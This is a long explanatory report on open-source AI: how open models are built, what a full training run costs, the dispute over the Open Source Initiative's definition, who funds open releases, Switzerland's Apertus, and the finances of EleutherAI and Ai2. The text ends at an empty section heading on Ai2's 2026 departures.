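# Open-source AI development: how it is funded and governed, and how safe its released models are

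## What counts as open-source AI, and what does it take to make a model?

Open-source AI is the practice of publishing trained AI models, and sometimes the data and code behind them, for anyone to use, study and change. The name comes from software, where programmers publish a program's human-readable source code under a licence that lets others modify and share it. A language model has no exact counterpart to source code. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and change the model. Developers disagree about how much else they should publish.

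By 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had 2.5 million public models and 13 million users, as Tech.eu reported in *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). Open projects face problems that closed ones mostly avoid. Few funders want to pay for something anyone can copy, publishing training data can lead to lawsuits, and a developer cannot recall a model once other people have downloaded it.

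### From raw text to a working model

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, has documented the making of a model more fully than almost anyone. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of building Ai2's Olmo 3 models, the larger of which has 32 billion weights.

Developers start by collecting web pages, scientific papers and computer code. They remove duplicates and poor material, then cut the text into tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Ai2 assembled a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens and drew a training mix of about 6 trillion from it. It published both, which is useful because a mix can repeat some documents and skip others, so researchers can't tell from the pool alone what the model read. Most companies publish neither their training text nor the code that filtered it. They disclose even less about synthetic data, which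 is text that another model wrote for training. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) describes a family of models from Abu Dhabi whose makers generated roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens, and says that the pipelines that produce training data are the part of development that open releases most rarely disclose.

Pretraining comes next and takes most of the computing. The model starts with random weights and predicts the next token in a passage. The training program measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, the main run took about 9.5 days on 512 chips and another 35 days on 1,024. Ai2 then trained it further on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-answering, and after that on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.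 A developer can publish the training code, the logs, the base model and its checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Many publish none of these. Alibaba, for example, released the finished Qwen 3 32B but not its base model.

Fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant. Ai2 did it in three steps. The model first imitated worked examples, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and receives a reward for good answers (for mathematics, a program can check the result). These steps took about nine days. The whole run lasted 56 days on 1,024 chips, and Ettinger and colleagues put its cost at $2.75 million, excluding earlier research. Nearly every open developer publishes the final weights from fine-tuning, but most withhold the examples and reward code.

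Outsiders can trust a model's test results only if they know what went into its training. If test questions were in the training text, a high score may reflect memory. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open experiments on reinforcement learning all started from models with undisclosed pretraining data, and that with such contamination, meaningless rewards can raise scores as much as correct ones. Developers can also publish their test code and settings along with their scores. When they don't publish the code and settings, the same model gets different scores on the same test in different papers, a problem that Stella Biderman, head of the open-model group EleutherAI, described to a US Senate forum (Biderman, in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*).

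The last stage is hosting, which means running the model on machines that answer users' requests. The owner of a closed model keeps this stage to itself and sells access. When the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can host the model, and rival firms can sell access to it.

### Open-weight, fully open, closed

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, even if its developer withholds everything else. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and documentation. People can use a closed model only through its owner's service. A company can offer both closed and open-weight models. OpenAI, for example, sells closed GPT models and has also published the weights of gpt-oss, as AI Central notes in *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

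GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is one of the strongest current open-weight models. AI Central counts its predecessor, GLM-5, among releases that include the weights but not the process that produced them. Users can run such a model on their own machines and fine-tune it, but they cannot check its training text for bias or copyrighted work.

The Institute of Foundation Models, part of a university in Abu Dhabi, launched K2-Horizon, a family of six fully open models, in September 2026. The largest has 375 billion weights. Reuters, in *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, contrasted the launch with those of Chinese developers who offer a download but little insight into how they built the model. The day after the launch, Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, found that the licence was in order but the promised training data was still missing.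 Xing's November paper lists the pretraining data among the released materials.

### The dispute over the definition

"Open source" has had an agreed meaning in software since the late 1990s, and the body that looks after it is the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit. In October 2024 it published version 1.0 of a definition for AI. A system qualifies if its terms let anyone use it for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply three things:

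- **Parameters:** the weights and other configuration settings.
- **Code:** the complete source code for processing the data, training the system and running it.
- **Data information:** enough detail about the training data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". This includes a description of all the data, where they came from and how the developer selected and filtered them, with a list of what others can obtain and where.

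The last item caused the dispute because it requires information about the training data but not the data itself. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, Kühn (2024) objected on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software. He argued that the public cannot reproduce the scientific process behind these systems without the training sets. He blamed the drafting process, in which the Initiative had decided that a definition no existing system could meet would be pointless. This gave influence to companies that stood to gain from having their products count as open source. Kühn did not claim to know the right rule, which he thought would take at least a decade to find, and he wanted the text reissued as recommendations.

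The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* replies that training data are not a model's source code. Engineers who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to the original data, and the volunteers who helped draft the definition judged the training and data-processing code more important for modifying a model. The FAQ adds that many laws let developers train on data they may not share, such as medical records, and that the definition of public domain varies by country. It argues that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

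Whether someone needs the training data to modify a model depends on the change they want to make. They can fine-tune the weights to write better legal summaries without seeing the pretraining text, but they need the documents to remove some of them and train again, or to find out where the model learned a false claim. A list of sources is a poor substitute because, as the Initiative concedes, web pages disappear. The Initiative's reply is convincing for hospital records but less so for ordinary web text, which Ai2 publishes and other developers could too. In its answers, the Initiative says that developers must share any data that anyone may freely copy and redistribute, but its definition asks only for a listing of publicly available data.

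Some people who share more than the definition requires still support it. EleutherAI, which lets anyone inspect its training data, endorsed it, and Biderman called it a necessary step, according to Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data*.

The best-known developers have not met even this softer requirement. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied the data recipe the definition asks for. The standard Mozilla applied is somewhat unclear, because the ten criteria printed with the result are those of the older software definition, which has no clause on training data. But when the Initiative's volunteers tried out the definition in 2024, models from EleutherAI, Ai2, Google and the research project LLM360 passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. Mozilla's report also praises a Swiss model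 that came with weights, data and training code. Most complete releases, however, are not among the most widely used models.

### Who releases models

Volunteer groups were early developers of open models. Independent researchers founded EleutherAI in 2020 because OpenAI had not released GPT-3, and it later became a non-profit. Non-profit institutes such as Ai2 employ staff to build models mainly for other researchers to study. Public consortia and universities train models with public resources, as the Swiss group did on state supercomputers. Start-ups give away weights to win customers and partners. The American start-up Reflection launched its open model with more than 40 partners, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. Large companies publish the most. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and Nvidia were among the biggest contributors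 to Hugging Face in the first half of 2026, according to a count in AI World's *The new engines of Open Source AI* (2026), which is part of a research programme that Nvidia supports.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about four months. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. In symbols, the gap on day *t* is

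gap(*t*) = *t* − max { *s* ≤ *t* : P[open(*t*) ≥ best(*s*)] ≥ 0.05 }

where open(*t*) is the score of the best open-weight model on day *t* and best(*s*) is the top score overall on day *s*. The four months are the average of these daily gaps. The probability P comes from resampling: Epoch redraws its benchmark results at random many times, recalculates the index each time, and counts how often the open model comes out ahead. One draw in twenty is enough for it to count as having caught up.

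The one-in-twenty rule is generous to open models. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 scored lower, but the margins of error overlap widely, so the two can count as level under the rule. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

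Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and closed companies do not always release their best models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of benchmark and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though poor hosting of open models by outside firms may inflate the private figure. The lag also varies by skill. In October 2026, Epoch's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

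All of these figures concern open-weight models. Fully open models are fewer and generally weaker, though the difference can be small between models of the same size. In Ai2's own tests, the latest 32-billion-weight Olmo scored higher than Qwen 3 32B on a 2025 mathematics contest (78.1 to 70.9) but lower on graduate-level science questions (57.5 to 67.3).

### The case for openness

The oldest argument for open models is that outsiders can study them. Biderman told the senators that because EleutherAI's training data are public, writers can check whether their work is in them, and researchers can test whether a model is producing something new or repeating its training data. Researchers can query closed models too, but she said that companies regularly suspend the accounts of people who probe the models' limits. She also described Minerva, a mathematics model that Google built in 2022 and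 did not let mathematicians use. EleutherAI set out to reproduce it, and academics at more than a dozen universities got in touch after EleutherAI released its version. Biderman had an interest in making this argument, because she was asking for public money for this kind of work, but the Minerva case supports it.

Price matters more to most users. According to Mozilla, on 1 September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla says this gap resets with every release cycle. Low prices also mean less revenue for the people who make the models. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Mozilla data in which open models account for 20% of usage but 4% of revenue.

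Companies and small countries tend to argue for open models on the grounds of local control. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines keeps its data in-house, and no supplier can withdraw the model or change its price. Mozilla gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. But local control takes work, and in Mozilla's survey 51% of developers who use open models got them into production, compared with 63% for closed models.

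Finally, advocates say that openness keeps power over AI from concentrating in a few companies. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) makes this argument in terms of competition. Biderman made it in terms of research money, most of which, in her view, went to a few firms that had stopped sharing their work. Publishing weights does make users less dependent on any one supplier. It does less to spread decisions about how models behave, because about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face. The Initiative warns that unless the developers of these models also publish data and code, their training choices become the defaults for everyone who builds on the models.

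## What does an open model cost, and who pays for it?

Training a capable mid-sized open model costs a few million dollars in computing, plus the cost of staff and earlier experiments. Because the developer then gives the weights away, it is hard to earn the money back by selling the model. Most organisations that fund open models therefore do so for other reasons.

### The cost of one training run

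Developers estimate the computing in a pretraining run with a short rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations, so the total is about six per weight per token.

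For a model with 32 billion weights and 6 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the larger Olmo 3, the calculation is:

- 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.15 × 10^24 operations
- at 4 × 10^14 operations per second on each chip, about 800,000 chip-hours
- at $2 per chip-hour, $1.6 million

The speed is the least certain of these numbers. Nvidia's H100, the chip Ai2 used, can in theory do about 10^15 operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. Ettinger and colleagues measured 41% of the theoretical maximum, or 1,960 tokens per second on each chip, which is close to the speed assumed above. They stopped the main run at 5.5 trillion tokens. At full speed that would take 780,000 chip-hours, but crashes and other engineering problems pushed it to about 977,000. Their timings for each stage add up to the $2.75 million total (figures rounded):

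| Part of the bill | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main run at full speed | 780,000 | $1.56 million |
| Crashes and slowdowns in the main run | 197,000 | $0.39 million |
| Other half of the cluster during the first 9.5 days | 117,000 | $0.23 million |
| Further pretraining on selected text and long documents | 61,000 | $0.12 million |
| Fine-tuning, including trial runs and tests | 221,000 | $0.44 million |
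| Total | 1,376,000 | $2.75 million |

The rule also works for much larger models, but N should count only the weights used for each token, which in many recent models are a fraction of the total. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, reports that Kimi K2 has 1 trillion weights, uses 32 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. At Ai2's speed and price, Kimi K2's main training run would take about 2.1 million chip-hours and cost $4.1 million. According to the guide, OpenAI's gpt-oss also took about 2.1 million chip-hours.

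Two dollars an hour was a reasonable price for an H100 in late 2025 but is low now. One-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 companies in the rental market. A broader index, in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, stands at $2.82 and has barely moved since mid-2025. Customers without a contract pay the most. The cloud company Nebius raised its price for them from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Ai2's 1.376 million chip-hours would cost $3.2 million at the March contract price, $3.9 million at the index price and $6.2 million at Nebius' new price.

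### What the final run leaves out

Ai2's $2.75 million leaves out the experiments behind its recipe, which its researchers worked out on models of 7 billion weights or fewer.

Experiments of this kind can use far more computing than the training run they prepare for. *LinMix* (2026) studied how to choose the mix of web pages, code and other text for pretraining. The researchers trained more than 7,000 tiny models on different mixes, then tested the best mixes on larger models. The largest had 4 billion weights and took 1,700 chip-hours to train once. The reported experiments took 34,000 chip-hours, and preliminary work and failed jobs raised the project's total to about 51,000, or thirty times as much as that one run. *LinMix* was a research study, so a developer preparing a single release might use proportionally less computing on experiments.

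Experiments can also save money. The Swiss public institutions that built Apertus, a fully open model, first tested its design on models with 1 and 3 billion weights. These tests improved training efficiency by 30–40%, according to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). The final run took about 6 million chip-hours, so a gain of that size is worth far more than the tests cost.

Large runs also break down often. On the Swiss computer, the average time between failures was a few hours, so the team saved a checkpoint every 250 training steps. Slow storage and a fault in the chip's driver software reduced the speed of early runs, and a bug in the operating system crashed whole machines. The total of 6 million chip-hours excludes failures, downtime and the slow start.

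Fine-tuning requires repeated runs because nobody can calculate the best settings in advance. For one stage, Ai2 tried four settings in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, for a total of about 37,000 chip-hours, or $74,000. Testing the resulting models is also expensive because a model that reasons step by step writes long answers to every test question.

Staff can easily cost more than the chips. Ettinger and colleagues name 30 core contributors to Olmo 3. At an assumed $200,000 each per year, which is modest for this field, a year of their time would cost $6 million. Preparing the data also takes labour and computing, and it takes more computing when a model writes some of the data. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, a third of what training on it takes, so generating 10 trillion synthetic tokens, like those used for K2-Horizon, is a large expense in itself.

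### Why public weights earn little

The developer of an open model, unlike the owner of a closed one, competes with every company that hosts the model. Amazon, Microsoft and specialist hosts such as Together AI sell access to open models, and their competition pushes prices toward the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains.

The developer has a cost that the other hosts don't. To break even, it must charge

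price per token = c + F / Q

where c is the cost of computing one token, F is what the developer spent on making the model, and Q is the number of tokens it sells before a better model replaces this one. A rival host only needs to charge c. Suppose a developer spent $20 million and sells 10 trillion tokens. It must then charge $2 per million tokens more than its rivals. If it sells 100 trillion, the difference falls to 20 cents, and some customers may pay that for faster service or for support from the people who built the model. A developer with enough customers of its own might therefore recover its costs even though others can sell the same model.

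Developers can also use the licence to limit resale, and American developers do so more often than Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute found that, among released models with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of Chinese models and 29% of American ones use the Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, which let anyone host a model and charge for it.

Mozilla calculates that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell to about a sixtieth of its starting level over 45 months. In August 2026 Mozilla recorded the first rise in an open model's list price, when DeepSeek raised what it charges for generated text by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. Chip rents, which affect every host, had been rising all year, so the increase alone doesn't show that DeepSeek's margin grew. It may still mean that a popular developer can charge more than the cost of computing.

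### Who pays, and what they get

No funder can take back a model that people have already downloaded. What each can withdraw is its support for the next one.

| Payer | What it contributes | What it gains | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Their own open models, engineers, access to chips | More customers who need chips | Future models and technical help |
| Cloud companies | Free or discounted chip-hours | Hosting customers and publicity | The chip-hours, once a grant ends |
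| Platform companies | Staff and computing, paid for by other products | Outside developers who build on their technology | The next release, or its open licence |
| Venture investors | Cash for start-ups | Shares in a company that may sell services | The next round of funding |
| Chinese laboratories | Their own computing and investors' money | Users abroad, buyers for paid access, a stronger case for a stock-market listing | The weights of their newest models |
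| Philanthropists | Grants and endowments | Research and public access they want to see | The next grant |
| Governments | Supercomputer time and salaries | Local skills, local-language models, less dependence on foreign suppliers | The next budget or allocation of chip-hours |

Nvidia has a clear commercial reason to fund open models. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager quoted in Axios's *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, estimates that about 70% of Nvidia's revenue comes from seven companies. Several of its largest customers, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, also compete with it on chips. If good models are free, thousands of smaller organisations can run their own, and all of them need hardware. Ellerbroek argues that cheaper models and cloud computing leave more of the money for chipmakers.

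The rental market gives this argument some support. SemiAnalysis describes the rapid adoption of open-weight models in late 2025 as one of the first signs of the surge in demand for chips, and says it is partly why the wait for Nvidia's newer chips is so long. Nvidia also doesn't have to pay to train every model from scratch. It built Llama-Nemotron on top of Meta's Llama, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* puts the reinforcement learning for it at 140,000 H100-hours, or $280,000 at Ai2's rate. Nvidia's interest in open models looks likely to last, but Ellerbroek is an outsider, and the company would have less reason to pay for them if they began to hurt the closed developers that buy so many of its chips.

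Donated computing helped start several open projects. *OLMo* (2024) acknowledges that Ai2's first Olmo model relied on Harvard's Kempner Institute and on a partnership with the chipmaker AMD and CSC, which runs the LUMI supercomputer. Such gifts cost companies less when they have idle chips. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis found chips for short-term rent sold out everywhere. At the contract prices it recorded, a donor of 800,000 H100-hours would have forgone $1.4 million in sales in October 2025 and $1.9 million five months later. By late October 2026, even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had in January, according to data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

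Platform companies pay for open models with revenue from other products, so they can stop without losing much income. Meta's change of course is the best-known example. The Manhattan Institute partly blames this funding arrangement for the weak position of American open models. Releases come irregularly, so developers can't plan around the next one. The leading American laboratories also keep their older models closed, partly because they fear rivals would train new models to copy them.

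Chinese laboratories have gained many users by releasing more often. The Manhattan Institute cites Hugging Face figures in which Chinese models made up 41% of downloads in the year to February 2026, and American models 36.5%. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese laboratories handled more than 45% of weekly volume by April 2026. The institute, which wants the United States to compete, attributes this mainly to price and says state subsidies helped. A laboratory with that many users can sell them faster access or newer models.

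Venture-funded start-ups need investors to believe that customers will eventually pay for services around the free weights. Some also seek government support. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan argues that countries should develop their own open-weight models to rely less on foreign suppliers. He works for Reflection, the American start-up, which would benefit if governments agreed.

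Ai2 and EleutherAI have both depended on philanthropists, who can fund work that no customer would buy, such as publishing checkpoints for other researchers. But both organisations have to raise money again for every new model.

A government can spend much less by adapting somebody else's model. Singapore's national AI programme took Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama and trained it on another 200 billion tokens, including text in South-East Asian languages. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that this took about 76,000 chip-hours. Apertus, which has the same number of weights, took roughly eighty times as much computing. But the cheaper approach only works while companies like Meta keep releasing good models.

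### Apertus, a model built with public money

Switzerland built its own open model, Apertus, through the Swiss AI Initiative. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, started the initiative in December 2023 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* lists more than 10 million chip-hours at the start and CHF 20 million from the ETH Domain, the group of federal universities and research institutes, along with industry partnerships and donations. The telecoms company Swisscom is the main commercial partner. Swisscom (2025) says that the chip-hours are also used for research on models for specific fields, so Apertus did not use all of them.

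Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained the larger Apertus model, which has 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. They used Alps, a computer in Lugano that is one of the ten most powerful in the world. It has 10,752 Nvidia chips, each combining a processor with an H100-class GPU, and the training used 2,048 to 4,096 of them over several months. At six operations per weight per token, the training took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and their more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10^24. The main run used 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $12 million at $2 an hour. The Swiss public already owned the computer, so instead of rent, the training took computer time that other research could have used, plus an estimated 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity from hydropower.

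In September 2025 the team released Apertus models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. It also published the checkpoints, the training and evaluation code, and the scripts that rebuild the training data. It trained the models only on openly available text and left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their text. About 40% of the data was in languages other than English, and the whole set covered 1,811 languages.

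Apertus's results depend heavily on the test. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found it the strongest fully open model on multilingual tests, and it translated between German and Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, better than Llama 3.3 did. It did badly in Ai2's tests, which are mostly in English. On the 2025 mathematics contest where the latest Olmo scored 78.1, the 70-billion-weight Apertus scored 0.1. Much of that gap comes from fine-tuning, because the first Apertus had no training in step-by-step reasoning, and Ai2's own previous model scored only 0.9. But the base models also differ. Apertus's scored 39.7 on a set of mathematics tests and Olmo 3's scored 61.9, although Apertus took about six times as much computing and has more than twice as many weights. For its money, the Swiss project got a model that covers unusually many languages but is weak in mathematics and code.

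In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026), Ibrahim reports that Apertus has been downloaded more than four million times, but finds that weak results on key tasks still hold it back. The canton of Ticino has installed an Apertus-based tool on its own systems to translate confidential documents, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. Someone still has to pay to run a model after it is published. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) describes a separate project that set aside over 115,000 chip-hours on 20 clusters for people outside Switzerland. More than ten providers now offer Apertus, including Swisscom and the hosting company Infomaniak, as Blick reported in *Apertus 2.0*. The Apertus developers also lacked a record of how people use the model, which companies get from their customers. Since September 2026, users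 of the privacy company Proton's assistant can choose to share anonymised chats with the developers.

Public support has continued. CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5 in July, along with smaller models and a service that runs Apertus for Swiss academics. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, the new version accepts more than text, reasons in steps and handles longer documents. Apertus 2.0 is training on thousands of chips in Lugano. The developers plan to release it in the first quarter of 2027 and a stronger version at the end of that year. The initiative gave 8.5 million chip-hours to large projects in its third funding round and has opened a fourth, according to the EPFL page that carries Petersen's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*.

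Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told a Zurich conference that Switzerland needs its own model because it can't count on access to foreign ones. Blick gives the example of June 2026, when Anthropic blocked access to Claude because of American export controls. A model like Apertus can meet that need without making a profit, but it has to be good enough for Swiss offices and companies to switch to it when a foreign supplier withdraws. Ibrahim's findings suggest that it isn't yet good enough for demanding work.

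### Does any business model pay for the next model?

Open models now have plenty of users. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek received more requests through OpenRouter in August 2026 than any other model developer, ending Google's 51 weeks in first place, and eight of the ten models with the most traffic had open weights. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who compare models before choosing, and open models still have a far smaller share of revenue than of usage.

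The companies that rent out chips are doing much better. Nebius reported revenue of $582.3 million for the second quarter of 2026, more than five times that of a year earlier, and expects $3 billion to $3.4 billion for the year. Developers of closed models are growing quickly too. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $25 billion in early 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Customers are willing to pay for AI, but when they use an open model, all of the money can go to a host that contributed nothing to its training.

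Traffic figures don't show how much of the revenue reaches an open-weight developer, so they can't be used to tell whether it earns enough to train its next model. That would require accounts that separate income from open models, income from closed products, and money from investors. The break-even formula suggests that a developer with as much traffic as DeepSeek has the best chance of earning enough. A smaller developer has to recover its costs from far fewer tokens, and prices have mostly fallen.

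The Manhattan Institute proposes that laboratories use revenue from their closed models to fund open ones, so that the open models don't need to make money themselves. The leading American laboratories want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate on security threats. Under the proposal, any laboratory that uses the exemption would have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow, since a release must be strong enough to compete with Chinese models and safe enough to publish, without threatening the laboratories' own intellectual property.

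## Can a non-profit keep building open models?

A non-profit can take donations, grants and free computing, but it has no shares to sell, so it can't raise money from investors as most AI developers do. EleutherAI and Ai2 are the best-known American non-profits that have built open language models, and both were still operating in late 2026. EleutherAI stopped trying to build the largest open models years ago. Ai2 had a far richer donor and kept going longer, but in 2026 the core of its language-model team left for Microsoft.

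### EleutherAI's volunteers and donated chips

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a server on the chat service Discord, aiming to build a public copy of GPT-3. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recall in *EleutherAI* that most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields. Anyone could join and read almost all of the discussion, and nobody received a salary.

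A member with an idea usually tried it alone first and then recruited other volunteers. Once they had a definite plan, they could ask EleutherAI for time on chips that its supporters provided. Phang and colleagues thank Google's TPU Research Cloud, which gives researchers access to Google's own AI chips, as well as CoreWeave and Lambda Labs, two companies that rent out Nvidia chips. EleutherAI could therefore train models with little money of its own, as long as its supporters kept providing chips.

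EleutherAI released GPT-Neo in 2021, in versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, later that year. GPT-NeoX-20B followed in early 2022 with 20 billion. Each was the largest public English-language model of GPT-3's type when it came out. But EleutherAI had set out to copy GPT-3 itself, which has 175 billion weights, about nine times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B.

Unpaid work was unreliable. Phang and colleagues describe volunteers who joined a project with enthusiasm, then drifted away, delivered late or never finished their work. Working in public also meant that a well-funded laboratory could take an idea from EleutherAI's Discord server and publish first. EleutherAI accepted that risk for the sake of openness, but it still needed a way to keep its contributors.

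### A small institute with several donors

Many of EleutherAI's core members had left by early 2023. Some had taken jobs elsewhere, and three groups had started new organisations, including Leahy and Black, who founded the alignment company Conjecture. When EleutherAI announced that it was becoming a non-profit research institute, it said the main obstacle had been that most contributors could not keep doing advanced research on top of a forty-hour working week. It became a non-profit so that it could use donations and grants to support full-time work.

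EleutherAI's first donors were mostly companies with a stake in open models. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave, Lambda, the design-software company Canva, and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub. Two years later, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) again named Hugging Face and Stability AI, along with two foundations, Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network. By then EleutherAI had supporters that did not sell AI products, but its budget was still under $3 million a year.

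According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, an unnamed prominent venture capitalist promised to raise $100 million for EleutherAI if it gave up its 501(c)(3) status, the American tax status of a charity. That would have covered more than thirty years of spending at its current rate. Biderman declined. Investors would have expected a return, which is hard to earn from models that anyone can copy, and they would probably have wanted a say in what EleutherAI released.

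Foundations that EleutherAI approached for grants often asked Biderman how they could know that she wouldn't "pull an OpenAI". OpenAI started as a non-profit, took about $137 million in donations in its first four years, and then created a company that could accept investment. If EleutherAI had taken the $100 million it was offered, its foundation donors would have had good reason to stop giving.

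Staying a charity made it harder for EleutherAI to keep staff. Biderman's employees have tripled or quadrupled their pay when they left for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If five employees earning $150,000 each were offered three times as much, matching those offers would cost an extra $1.5 million a year, half of EleutherAI's budget.

Biderman told the Chronicle that EleutherAI no longer focuses on building the largest open models "because there are other people doing it", with far larger budgets. EleutherAI gave a similar reason in 2023, saying it had trained large models because researchers had no other way to get access to one, and that other developers were now releasing them. The change was therefore partly a result of success, but EleutherAI probably couldn't have continued anyway. The computing for Olmo 3 alone cost $2.75 million, which would have used up almost all of EleutherAI's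 annual budget.

EleutherAI still trained models after 2022, but smaller ones for a different purpose. It published the Pythia family of models (2023) with their checkpoints and the order of their training data, so that researchers can study how models learn. It also maintains public training data, a training framework and the Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for testing models. These cost much less than a large training run, and other developers rely on them.

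In 2023, EleutherAI announced that "over twenty" regular contributors were doing research full-time. In November 2026, it reported having 15 full- and part-time staff, who worked with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. It is unclear whether the payroll shrank, because the 2023 figure may include people employed by other organisations and the 2026 figure includes part-time staff. But EleutherAI has not grown into a large laboratory.

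### Ai2 and Paul Allen's money

Ai2 began with far more money. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started it in 2014 and later endowed it with $125 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The Seattle technology news site GeekWire reports that the rest of its funding came first from Allen's company Vulcan, then from his estate, and then from the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created under instructions Allen left. The fund launched publicly in August 2025 and is now Ai2's main backer, so different people decide how to spend Allen's money.

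With this support, Ai2 grew to about 200 people and could afford to publish everything behind its models. It released the first Olmo in early 2024, and Ettinger and colleagues followed with Olmo 3 in November 2025. Nathan Lambert, who helped lead the fine-tuning, recalls in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that Ai2 had planned to release Olmo 3 in June or July. The release slipped, but the team got the chance to train a bigger model than planned.

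Changes of plan like this are easier when a donor pays for the whole institute, because managers who control the annual budget can move chips and people to a project that looks promising. A donor that pays for individual proposals decides in advance which projects go ahead and can decline a whole type of work. General-purpose language models are hard to fund this way because they need months of experiments before anyone knows how good the final model will be.

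People with knowledge of Ai2's funding told GeekWire in March 2026 that the fund was making this change. They expected its future grants to favour practical uses of AI over open foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others adapt. The fund's spokesperson replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its programme strategies. The spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied a move to proposals, so the account relies on GeekWire's unnamed sources.

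The fund's other grants fit this account but don't prove it. The fund supports a biological design project at the Allen Institute, the University of Washington and the Fred Hutch Cancer Center, according to the Allen Institute's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence*. The researchers will build open models and datasets, so the fund's interest in applications doesn't mean it opposes openness. It may prefer to fund a model that helps biologists rather than another general-purpose assistant.

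Ai2 had already been moving towards applications. It had built Skylight, which detects illegal fishing, and EarthRanger, which tracks wildlife. In early 2025, Ted Schmitt, who directs its conservation work, told the Chronicle that companies would do some things without Ai2's help and that the institute should look for the gaps they leave. The fund's reported preference would strengthen this applied work at the expense of the Olmo team.

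### The departures of 2026

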